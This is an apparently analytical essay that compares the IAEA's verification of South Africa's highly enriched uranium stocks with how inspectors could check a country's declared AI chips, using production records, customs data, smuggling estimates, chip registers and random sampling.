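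The IAEA's 1992 report did not give the size of either discrepancy. Cochran estimated the Y Plant's discrepancy from the AEC's remark that the 526 kg uncertainty was over five times the "actual discrepancy". He reasoned that the discrepancy must be below 105 kg, and probably above 88 kg because the AEC would otherwise have said six times. The lower figure depends on a guess about the AEC's wording. The upper figure is about four significant quantities, enough for two of South Africa's gun-type bombs. Cochran calculated that a more advanced implosion weapon, which uses explosives to compress its uranium, might need only 12.5 kg of uranium-235.

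The direction of the discrepancy was also worrying, because the balance implied that the plant had made more HEU than South Africa declared. The AEC replied that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran pointed out that better measurements could widen the gap as easily as close it, and in 1994 he thought only South Africa knew which answer was right. The Z Plant result makes the AEC's explanation more believable, since the same organization kept both sets of accounts, but it does not prove anything about the Y Plant's own cylinders.

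### Losses inside the plant

Uranium deposited inside the equipment added to the problem of poorly measured tails. The Y Plant mixed uranium hexafluoride with hydrogen and sent the mixture spinning at high speed through narrow tubes, so that the heavier molecules moved outward. The two gases can react to form a solid that settles inside the equipment. In August 1979 a massive reaction of this kind stopped the plant. It resumed operation in April 1980 but delivered no more HEU until July 1981.

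Cochran did not know how much of the gas in the plant the operators recovered after the accident. Smaller losses continued in normal operation. The AEC gave the inspectors technical reports, written while the plant was running, on chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials. The location of these losses matters because a kilogram of uranium at the end where 90 percent HEU came out contained over a hundred times as much uranium-235 as a kilogram of feed. Losing a few kilograms there would leave a visible gap in the balance, even without any theft.

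The AEC had tried to keep track of such gaps. In each year of operation it calculated its "material unaccounted for", the difference between the material recorded in its books and what it could find, and reported the result to its board along with the financial audit. It gave these figures to the inspectors, who decided not to use them. The staff had lacked instruments to measure uranium sitting in the equipment, and the managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain it out, so nobody knew how large the errors were in these seemingly precise figures.

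### How much HEU the plant could have made

A balance has another weakness that better measurement cannot fix. If the operators had run the plant in secret for a few months and left the feed, HEU and tails from those months out of the accounts, all three totals would be too low, but the balance would still close.

The inspectors' second test could detect this, because the plant would have needed time to do the extra work. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The standard formula gives each stream of uranium a value per kilogram, *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], where *x* is its share of uranium-235. The work done is the total value of the uranium that comes out minus the total value of the uranium that goes in. For the simplified plant in the table, it comes to about 125,000 units. If the machinery could have done 200,000 units in the hours it ran, inspectors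 would need an explanation for the difference of about 75,000.

To find out what the Y Plant could have done, the team reconstructed its operation from several thousand daily records. Von Baeckmann and colleagues list the main entries as the number of separation modules available, the feed rate, and the analyses of the feed, product and tails. The team also had registers of when each stage was out of service and how much electricity the plant used. One inspector, whom the PNNL transcript calls only Rich, recalls that they recreated fifteen years of operation with hand calculators.

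The plant had produced HEU for much less than fifteen years. From public information, Cochran divided up the time between late 1974, when the first stages started, and February 1990:

| Activity | Months |
|---|---|
| Running in part while construction continued | 27 |
| Running in full before HEU could be withdrawn | 25 |
| Shut down after the 1979 accident | 8 |
| Making fuel for Koeberg | 6 |
| Making HEU | 115.5 |

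By Cochran's estimates, the plant averaged about 7.7 kg of 90 percent HEU in each month it spent making material for weapons. To make one undeclared significant quantity, about 28 kg of such HEU, the AEC would have had to run the whole plant for about three and a half months and feed it nearly ten tonnes of natural uranium. It would then have had to remove those months from the feed register, the product register, the daily module logs and the electricity figures without leaving contradictions. It would also have had to hide the tails, which would have weighed almost as much as the feed.

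A cascade (the chain of stages in an enrichment plant) takes a long time to build up its full range of enrichment, and until then it uses power and feed without delivering HEU. The Y Plant took ten months to do this in 1977 and fifteen after the accident. Cochran could not tell how much of those fifteen months the process required and how much went on repairs and adjustments. If the plant had secretly produced HEU at its average rate for all fifteen months, it would have made about 115 kg, containing roughly as much uranium-235 as the discrepancy he inferred. The team therefore had good reason to read the shutdown and restart logs line by line.

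Electricity use could only partly help with this. The AEC had figures for the restart, but none for 1978 and 1979, when it made the HEU for its first device. A cascade also uses power while it is delivering no product, so high use does not prove that the plant was making HEU, though low use is good evidence that many stages were off.

The calculation also assumed that the plant started with natural uranium. If the operators had fed it uranium already enriched to 3.25 percent and discarded the leftover uranium at 0.711 percent, each kilogram of 90 percent HEU would have needed about 57 units of separative work instead of about 158. The plant could then have made nearly three times as much HEU in the same time. In 1981 South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium that was not under safeguards, and it kept the suppliers' names and shipping papers confidential. The AEC said this uranium was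 for Koeberg's fuel. The inspectors analyzed samples and found no evidence that anyone had fed it into either enrichment plant, and the records they examined supported the AEC's account.

In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount of enriched uranium the Y Plant could have produced was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. It did not publish the calculation or a margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell how small a hidden stock the test would have revealed. It matters a great deal whether that minimum was enough uranium for one bomb or for five.

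### Whether the logbooks were genuine

An organization that could hide HEU could also write false logbooks. The South Africans would not let the original records leave the country, but they let the inspectors take samples. Perricos recalls giving pieces of paper to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which estimated their age from the ink and other features. All of the agencies reported dates that matched the records.

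Rich was already convinced. He says that as he read the logs, he began to recognize the habits of the people who had filled them in, and he did not think anybody could fake that. The argument is reasonable, because a forger would have had to imitate many operators over fifteen years while keeping the numbers consistent. But it is hard to know how much weight to give his impression, since nobody else can check it.

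The laboratory tests are better evidence. They make it very unlikely that the AEC wrote the sampled pages in 1991 to deceive inspectors, but they cannot show that the numbers an operator wrote down in 1982 were correct. The plant's history gives some reason to trust those numbers. South Africa was outside the NPT and had kept the Y Plant closed to inspectors, so an operator in 1982 had nobody to deceive, and he needed correct readings to keep a difficult plant running. The main limitation is that the account of the tests comes from the inspectors' memories. The IAEA's 1993 report confirms that the AEC supplied samples of original records but does not mention any dating results.

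### What narrowed the gap

Members of the team made four more visits after the 1992 report, partly to review particular periods of operation again with AEC staff. This review substantially reduced the discrepancy, and the IAEA, which again gave no figures, judged the remainder to be within the uncertainty expected of old plant records.

According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, the most useful records were those of HEU recovered after the plant closed. When workers dismantled and cleaned the plant, they found uranium in places that nobody could measure while it was running. South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg of HEU. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) gives a total of 993 kg, because it includes some 70 kg that the AEC recovered, identified or measured after the closure. This material came from scrap, powders, filters and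 cold traps (devices that freeze uranium out of a gas), though some of the increase came from recalculating earlier amounts.

The extra HEU contained about 30 kg of uranium-235. If Cochran's inference was right, this would have closed about a third of the gap. Better figures for chemical losses and the tails could account for more of it, but no published source divides the rest between them.

Albright's total also allows a check on Cochran's original calculation. Cochran's reading of the tails implied that the HEU for weapons and for the SAFARI-1 research reactor contained about 794 kg of uranium-235. Albright's 993 kg of HEU contained 677 kg. The 117 kg difference is more than four times the 25 kg significant quantity, but less than a quarter of the AEC's stated uncertainty. The balance did not prove that nothing was missing. The production-capacity test made a large hidden stock hard to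 believe in, because that test did not depend on knowing the average uranium-235 content of 371 tonnes of tails.

Kelley thinks that accounting for the material was complicated but well within the abilities of the IAEA's specialists, unlike checking what had happened to the weapons. He is probably right about their abilities, but they could not have accounted for the material without logbooks that South Africa might well have thrown away.

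Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, explains the improvement differently. In a summary of the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), he writes that the HEU figures became consistent after inspectors added previously unreported HEU from the weapons program. If he is right, de Klerk's disclosure in March 1993 revealed uranium that was missing from the 1991 inventory.

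The IAEA's 1993 report, which Heinonen cites, contradicts him. The inspectors audited HEU transfers between the AEC and Armscor and found that all the HEU sent for weapons was back at the AEC, and subject to safeguards, when the agreement took effect in September 1991. The 1991 inventory therefore already included the melted-down weapons uranium and omitted only that uranium's history.

The declared HEU contained well over 500 kg of uranium-235, enough to run SAFARI-1 for about 150 years at the 3.6 kg a year that Cochran estimated it used at reduced power. Von Baeckmann and colleagues say the IAEA recognized that such a stock might have come from an abandoned weapons program. De Klerk later confirmed this, but his confirmation did not change the weight of the ingots or the uranium balance. Heinonen may have been thinking of the 70 kg recovered from the closed plant, which was new to the accounts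 but had never been in a weapon.

### Where the HEU went

The disclosure let the inspectors follow the weapons uranium through Armscor. Officials had destroyed most of the program's documents, but the dismantling records for the HEU parts survived and were detailed enough for the team to match Armscor's figures with the AEC's accounts. The inspectors had no such records for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because the AEC and Armscor had considered it ordinary metal and had not recorded sending it to the program.

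Albright gives the amounts assigned to each use by September 1991. The row above the total is the difference between what the plant produced and what the AEC had assigned.

| Use | HEU | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 478 kg | 418 kg |
| SAFARI-1 fuel | 213 kg | 98 kg |
| Blending into power-reactor fuel | 169 kg | 111 kg |
| Protea, a zero-power research reactor | 5 kg | 2 kg |
| Other, mostly never assigned | 128 kg | 48 kg |
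| Total | 993 kg | 677 kg |

Less than half of the HEU went to the weapons program, although that share contained most of the uranium-235. Of the 478 kg the program received, about 88 kg became scrap that the AEC recycled and 6 kg was lost in processing. The remaining 385 kg or so was in the cores of the six finished weapons and the unfinished seventh. That averages 55 kg per core, the same amount Barletta and Ellington report for the first device. At least one core was probably only about 80 percent enriched, since the plant did not reach 90 percent in its early years.

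Without enrichment levels, the HEU total could suggest that South Africa had built more weapons than it admitted. Cochran calculated in 1994 that there was enough HEU for five more, but suspected that much of the surplus was less enriched than the bomb designers wanted. Albright's figures support this, since the SAFARI-1 material averaged 46 percent enrichment and much of the rest had come out of the plant in filters and powders at about 42 percent.

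The blending also complicated the count. The AEC had mixed 169 kg of HEU with less enriched uranium to make fuel for power stations, so it no longer existed as HEU, and inspectors had to trace it through the records of the conversion and fuel plants. If the AEC had invented some of this blending, it could have kept the HEU and reported it as used. The team calculated separate balances for these plants and found that the declared amounts matched the recorded transfers.

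South Africa joined the NPT with a little over 800 kg of HEU, which it could keep under inspection. It used some in the SAFARI-1 reactor, as fuel and to make medical isotopes. Albright estimates that 700 to 750 kg remained at the end of 2014, including 220 to 250 kg of unused material at 80 or 90 percent enrichment. In August 2024 the minister responsible, Gwede Mantashe, confirmed that the country still had HEU and had declared it to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024). The level of enrichment remains classified.

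### The waste drums

Some of the HEU was in the plant's waste. The AEC had put used filters, uranium deposits and pieces of equipment into thousands of drums and stacked them on a hill, probably the waste store named Radiation Hill in its declaration. Even if the drums contained an average of only 5 grams of uranium-235 each, 5,000 of them would contain a significant quantity.

The inspectors needed at least a rough figure for this waste to complete the material balance. A proper random sample would sometimes require reaching the last drum in the last row. Perricos recalls that there were cobras and pythons among the drums. The drums also held a mix of objects and enrichment levels, which made them much harder to measure than a clean ingot. His team settled for an estimate.

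The IAEA and South Africa spent several more years after the 1993 verdict improving their measurements of the drums. The work raised the declared stock of HEU, though Albright believes the increase was relatively small and leaves it out of his totals. Some of the roughly 10 kg that the AEC had written off as processing losses may have been in the drums. Strictly speaking, the 1991 inventory had therefore omitted some HEU that South Africa possessed. But the drums were on the AEC's own site, where inspectors had already been trying to measure them.

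## Counting a country's AI chips from production and sales records

The IAEA could not calculate South Africa's uranium balance precisely, because nobody knew the average uranium-235 content of 371 tonnes of depleted uranium. A balance of AI chips should be easier to calculate, because repeated counts of the same chips should agree. If the count does not match the production and sales records, either chips or records are missing.

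The balance is the number of chips a country has made and imported, minus those it has exported or scrapped. It should equal the number the country declares. Suppose Morland, an invented country with far more chips than Arvenia, declares 990,000.

| Term | Chips | Main record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 100,000 | Output of chip, packaging and memory factories | Morland's own companies keep it |
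| Imported | + 980,000 | Chip makers' sales ledgers; customs data | Leaves out smuggled chips |
| Exported | − 50,000 | Customs data at both ends | The chips may never have left |
| Failed and scrapped | − 30,000 | Disposal certificates | Owners can write off working chips |
| Expected stock | 1,000,000 | | |
| Declared stock | 990,000 | | |
| Missing | 10,000 | | |

Five years of chip records would cover nearly all AI computing power, whereas the uranium balance needed logbooks from the 1970s. Sales have grown so quickly that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's total, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI.

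### Factory output and sales ledgers

An AI chip needs a piece of an advanced silicon wafer, several stacks of fast memory and a packaging step that joins the two. *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. With so few suppliers, inspectors could estimate the world's production from several companies' books. If the memory makers had shipped enough for 1.2 million chips but the chip designers had recorded only 1 million sales, inspectors would need to find out what happened to the rest of the memory.

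Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from outside. It estimates the number of wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported monthly capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures. It then compares these amounts with what its estimated chip sales would have used. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* recommends this as a cross-check on the sales figures. Like the calculation of how much HEU the Y Plant could have made, the comparison puts a ceiling on production without relying on the accounts of the finished product. But it cannot show which country the chips went to.

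Inspectors can count AI chips from sales ledgers. Nvidia does not publish its ledger, so Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from computing products ($111.0 billion between February and October 2025), divides it among chip models using comments to investors, and works out the number of chips from their prices. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An inspector with access to the ledger would have an exact count of the chips sold.

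Sales records show the first buyer, who may not be the one that ends up with the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The buyer's address can also mislead. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identifies two of Nvidia's California customers as Chinese-owned, but an inspector relying on sales records would have counted both as American.

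Sales records will not include finished chips that have not yet been sold. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 H200s, a successor to the H100, were unsold at the start of 2026. That is equal to about 70 percent of Morland's stock, so the rules would have to specify which state declares a manufacturer's inventory.

### Customs data and scrap

Customs categories were not designed for counting AI chips. Most of these chips cross borders inside servers, which customs officers record as computers. The problem affects chips of every kind. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that domestic production and reported chip imports together account for only half of the chips the United States uses. An inspector who added up Morland's imports under "chips" could miss most of its AI hardware even if no one had lied.

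Comparing the records of both countries in a trade is more useful. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At roughly $34,000 per chip, including the server, that would be about 95,000 chips. Some of the servers may have held ordinary processors, so this figure is closer to a maximum for that route than a count.

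China, the importing country, had the more complete record here because selling chips that the United States has banned from export is legal in China. Importers therefore had little reason to deceive Chinese customs, just as a Y Plant operator in 1982 had nobody to deceive. That would change once China joined an agreement limiting its chips, so records from before the negotiations would be more reliable than later ones.

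False labels can mislead both customs offices. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabeled goods and companies that looked legitimate. Export licenses do not solve the problem. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the US government has approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, but an approval only sets a maximum for what the seller may ship.

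A government could hide chips most easily by overstating how many it had scrapped. Morland says it scrapped 30,000 chips. If it scrapped only 20,000 and kept the other 10,000, it would have 1,010,000 chips but could declare a million, and the balance would still close. If inspectors knew only that the true figure lay between 20,000 and 40,000, they could not rule out that ordinary breakdowns explained the 10,000 chips missing from the table. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, which is reasonable for a world total that grows so fast but would not be adequate for a national declaration.

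Disposal certificates would help if they listed serial numbers and an independent observer watched the destruction. Otherwise an owner could destroy a dead chip and file the certificate under the number of a working one. Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which would at least give owners a reason to keep the paperwork.

### The world's chips and their owners

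Epoch's estimates are the closest thing to a worldwide balance. Koopmanschap and Barten use them to report a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million have other owners.

The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten write "chips". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, citing a New York Times article, puts Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.12 million attributed to China. The number of physical chips would differ, because a newer chip counts as more than one H100 and an older one as less. This matters a lot for a declaration, because an inspector counts physical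 chips and has to know which kind they are.

Not all of the 4.5 million chips are hidden. Epoch infers that the Chinese share went to companies in China, but does not divide it among them. The 3.36 million includes chips owned by smaller companies that Epoch knows about, as well as chips whose owners it cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

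That limit is uncertain, because an error of 5 percent in the world total would by itself amount to a million chips. Tracing a chip to an owner also does not show where it is. Epoch has matched only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips to particular data centers, and a well-known company could keep some of its chips in a secret building. But the million chips are spread over many owners and countries, so one government probably doesn't hold most of them in one place.

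The count is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a sales database update on 24 November 2026, but its summary gives no new world total. It does report that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months. If the total stock has grown at that rate since the end of 2025, it reached roughly 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, a tenth of the older total.

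### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the number from both the supply side and the demand side of the trade.

The first method starts with chips that left legal supply chains. Epoch listed the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The resulting estimate was about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

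Two cases account for about nine tenths of the listed total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment through a front company, though the only amount they explicitly say in the indictment reached China is $510 million. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites.

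The Megaspeed case is a small example of chip accounting that left 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They may be in China, in transit, or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch's model allows for none of them having reached China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. If someone else found the chips, inspectors could settle the matter by checking their serial numbers.

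The adjustment for undetected smuggling affects the estimate more than any single case. Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. If investigators know of 100 smuggled chips, the actual total could therefore be anywhere from 125 to 1,000. Epoch based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because little is known about chip smuggling.

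The second method starts with dealers inside China. A Wall Street Journal investigation in 2024 counted more than 70 distributors. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of dealers by a range for how many chips each sells in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch gives the first method more weight in its combined estimate because the indictments contain actual quantities.

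Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. A ChinaTalk analyst later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The overlap is limited evidence of accuracy because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch also took much of its dealer model from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions about dealers would affect all three estimates.

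Only a tiny part of this trade shows up in documents that name individual chips. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, or perhaps 400 chips at Megaspeed's prices. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. If Epoch's median is even roughly right, such a search would find about one smuggled chip in a thousand.

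Smuggling can leave a large gap in a balance built on official imports. Epoch AI bases China's share of Nvidia chips on reported sales and does not include smuggled ones. If China declared exactly those 1.12 million H100-equivalents, its declaration would match the official record but leave out 37 percent of the country's real stock on Epoch's median estimate, or 21 to 59 percent across the range. The balance would still close because both sides would omit the same chips. A secret production run at the Y Plant could have escaped the uranium balance in the same way.

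Chipmakers' sales records include the chips smuggled into China but list them under another country. That country would have fewer chips than the records show, so inspectors could find China's extra chips by checking declarations from Malaysia and Singapore, provided those countries had also joined the agreement. Owners in China might also come forward, especially under an amnesty for illegally acquired chips.

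### Chips made in China

Outsiders have the fewest records of the chips China makes itself. Nvidia reports its revenue to investors every quarter, and TSMC is a separate company with its own accounts. Far less information is available about Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure as a whole is opaque.

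A factory's output depends heavily on its yield, the share of chips that work. Consider a hypothetical factory that processes 10,000 wafers a year, each with room for 60 large AI chips. At a yield of 40 percent it makes 240,000 working chips, and at 50 percent it makes 300,000. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers but not which yield was right could not tell whether another 60,000 chips existed. The average uranium-235 content of the depleted uranium created much the same uncertainty in South Africa.

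An inspector inside the factory would get a better count, because manufacturers test every chip and keep the results to improve the process. But those records come from the company whose declaration is in question, as the Y Plant's logbooks came from its operator. To check them, inspectors could compare them with purchases of wafers and memory, and with the serial numbers of chips in use.

Records of memory sales may be the best check for now. As long as Huawei depends on foreign memory, its suppliers' sales records put an upper limit on how many chips it can have finished. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Smuggled or stockpiled memory would weaken the check, and if China built a large memory industry, those records would be held in China too.

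The low forecast limits how much undeclared production could matter, but China's existing total remains very uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing power rented abroad. Epoch's October 2026 estimate, based on trade data, is that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Neither estimate is precise enough to verify a declaration, though either would expose one that was several times too small.

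### What 10,000 missing chips could do

Morland's missing chips are only 1 percent of its expected stock, and an accountant might wave the difference through. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of it. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so 10,000 H100s could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

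The result would be about 7.7 × 10²⁵ with the lower-precision arithmetic and 50 percent utilization assumed for Arvenia's rented chips. It would more than double again if the missing chips were Nvidia's newer B200s.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure is a ceiling, so some of those models may have needed much less. Morland's missing H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months at the slower rate and four months at the faster one. The chips alone would not give Morland a leading model, because it would still need the data, the staff and enough spare computing power for experiments. But computing power would no longer be the obvious obstacle, and the amount needed keeps falling.

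Whether a 1 percent error is tolerable depends on what the agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that limit the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would pass in three days at the slower rate. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, which they would pass in a month. The other two allow up to 10²⁷, which would take eight years. A balance accurate to 1 percent would be quite good evidence of compliance with the last two proposals but nearly useless for the first.

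### Chip registers and location checks

Errors that cancel out can also go unnoticed in totals. If Morland hid 10,000 working chips and padded its list with 10,000 dead ones, the totals would still match. A register of individual chips would prevent this. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when testing it, and every later seller and buyer would confirm the transfer. If a chip went missing, inspectors would know who had it last.

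Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. They argue that if every new chip entered a register at the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only when a state joined. That seems right if the tracking works, but the initial AI declaration would still be the hard part. For chips already sold, someone would have to reconstruct the register from sales ledgers and owners' reports.

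A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the chip's owner could delay the reply but not speed it up. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip therefore cannot be more than 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen.

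This suits export controls, which mainly need to establish that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to China. It is less useful for checking a declaration, because a chip in an undeclared building would respond about as quickly as one in a declared building across town. An owner could also leave a chip disconnected. Inspectors could not tell whether a chip that did not respond was hidden, broken or still in its box, so they would have to treat it as missing until somebody saw it. Somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could also send its responses from another machine.

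The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require similar checks on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let the government choose among periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, certificates from US-based companies that keep control of their chips, location checks by signal, and other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

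The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

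As of early December 2026 the bill was not law. In November it was one of three chip bills being considered for the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the defense bill, and expected the text within days. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

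Even then, the law would fall well short of a national register. The March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and applies it to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would exempt chips that stay in the United States and, it seems, chips already abroad that do not change hands. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, since the IAEA had learned very little from inspections that Iraq could predict.

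### Checking a sample of the chips

Inspectors can test Morland's declaration by checking a random sample instead of all million chips. If a share *p* of the chips on a list is missing and inspectors pick *n* chips from the list at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including a missing chip.

If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers from Morland's declaration and find all 300 chips, they have tested the declaration's correctness but not its completeness. To test completeness, they should pick serial numbers from the chip makers' ledgers of sales to Morland, and ask Morland to produce each chip or prove that it exported or destroyed it. Those ledgers would not include chips that Morland had smuggled in or made itself, so inspectors would also need to sample the ledgers for other countries and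 the test records from Morland's factories.

AI chips usually sit eight to a server, and someone hiding them would probably take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in 38 servers would cover 304 chips but give inspectors only about a 32 percent chance of finding a gap. They should instead spread their checks across 300 different servers. Software can read out the serial numbers, but Morland controls the machines it runs on, so inspectors would want to open some servers and look.

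A failed check would not prove that Morland had cheated. If owners had lost track of half a percent of their chips, a sample of 300 would include one or two missing chips. Inspectors would then have to trace each one to its last known owner, which is slow but manageable for a handful.

Sampling cannot enforce the lowest proposed limits. Scher and colleagues would require inspection of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to check about 170,000 chips out of a million to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16 were missing.

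## What site visits in South Africa found and missed

Inspectors can sample AI chips at random from sellers' lists, but inspectors in South Africa had no such list of buildings. They knew about the places the government had declared and a few others they had heard of. They visited in two rounds, one before de Klerk disclosed the weapons program in March 1993 and one after. The second round revealed a good deal about what the first had missed.

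### The first round

Between December 1991 and August 1992 the IAEA's team visited nine of the fifteen places in South Africa's initial report. It left out the reactors, which were already under older inspection agreements. The team also visited eleven places not on the list. Nine of these were workshops, stores and laboratories at Pelindaba, the AEC's research center near Pretoria. The other two were a uranium ore plant near Johannesburg and an Air Force target range in the Kalahari Desert.

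The South Africans let the team into every place it asked to see. In September 1992 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the list of facilities was incomplete, and added that it had no other information pointing to undeclared ones. But the list omitted the Circle, a plant about 15 km from Pelindaba where Armscor had kept all six finished weapons in vaults, and the team did not ask to see it.

### The shed at Vastrap

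The team asked to visit the Vastrap target range, north of the town of Upington, because of information it had received. In 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted preparations for an underground nuclear test there. According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (Pabian, 1995), the exposure removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions.

In 1992 the inspectors found a corrugated metal building at Vastrap, about twenty meters square, with a concrete floor. Their hosts said the Air Force used it for storage and as a workshop. A large concrete ramp, apparently cast on the spot, stood on one side of the floor. The team took environmental samples (traces of material for laboratory analysis) in and around the building. It reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives at the site.

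The building stood over a shaft 391 meters deep and 0.9 meters wide. Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, explains that Armscor put it up in 1987 and 1988, when it restored the site to keep open the option of a test. A second shaft nearby was 215 meters deep. According to Kelley, the South Africans passed the building off as a garage and hid the top of the shaft with a stand for draining engine oil. The stand is probably the ramp in the 1992 report. (Kelley dates the garage story to 1993, the year he joined the South African visits, but the IAEA had described the building a year earlier.)

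The team's finding was literally correct. South Africa had planned a rehearsal for September 1977 using a device with no HEU, and called it off when the preparations were discovered. Nobody had exploded a nuclear device at Vastrap, so the samples would have been clean whether or not there was a shaft under the floor. The more useful question was whether anyone had prepared for a test. The inspectors described the ramp in a ten-page report, so one of them may have found it odd, but nothing in the report indicates that they asked to look underneath.

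Kelley credits inspectors with eventually discovering the shaft. By the spring of 1993 South Africa was in any case describing both shafts as part of its former program, and Armscor planned how to fill them, with suggestions from the IAEA. Workers poured in sand and cast reinforced concrete plugs at several levels. Inspectors watched the work from 26 to 30 July 1993, and members of the team returned to check it on 11 August.

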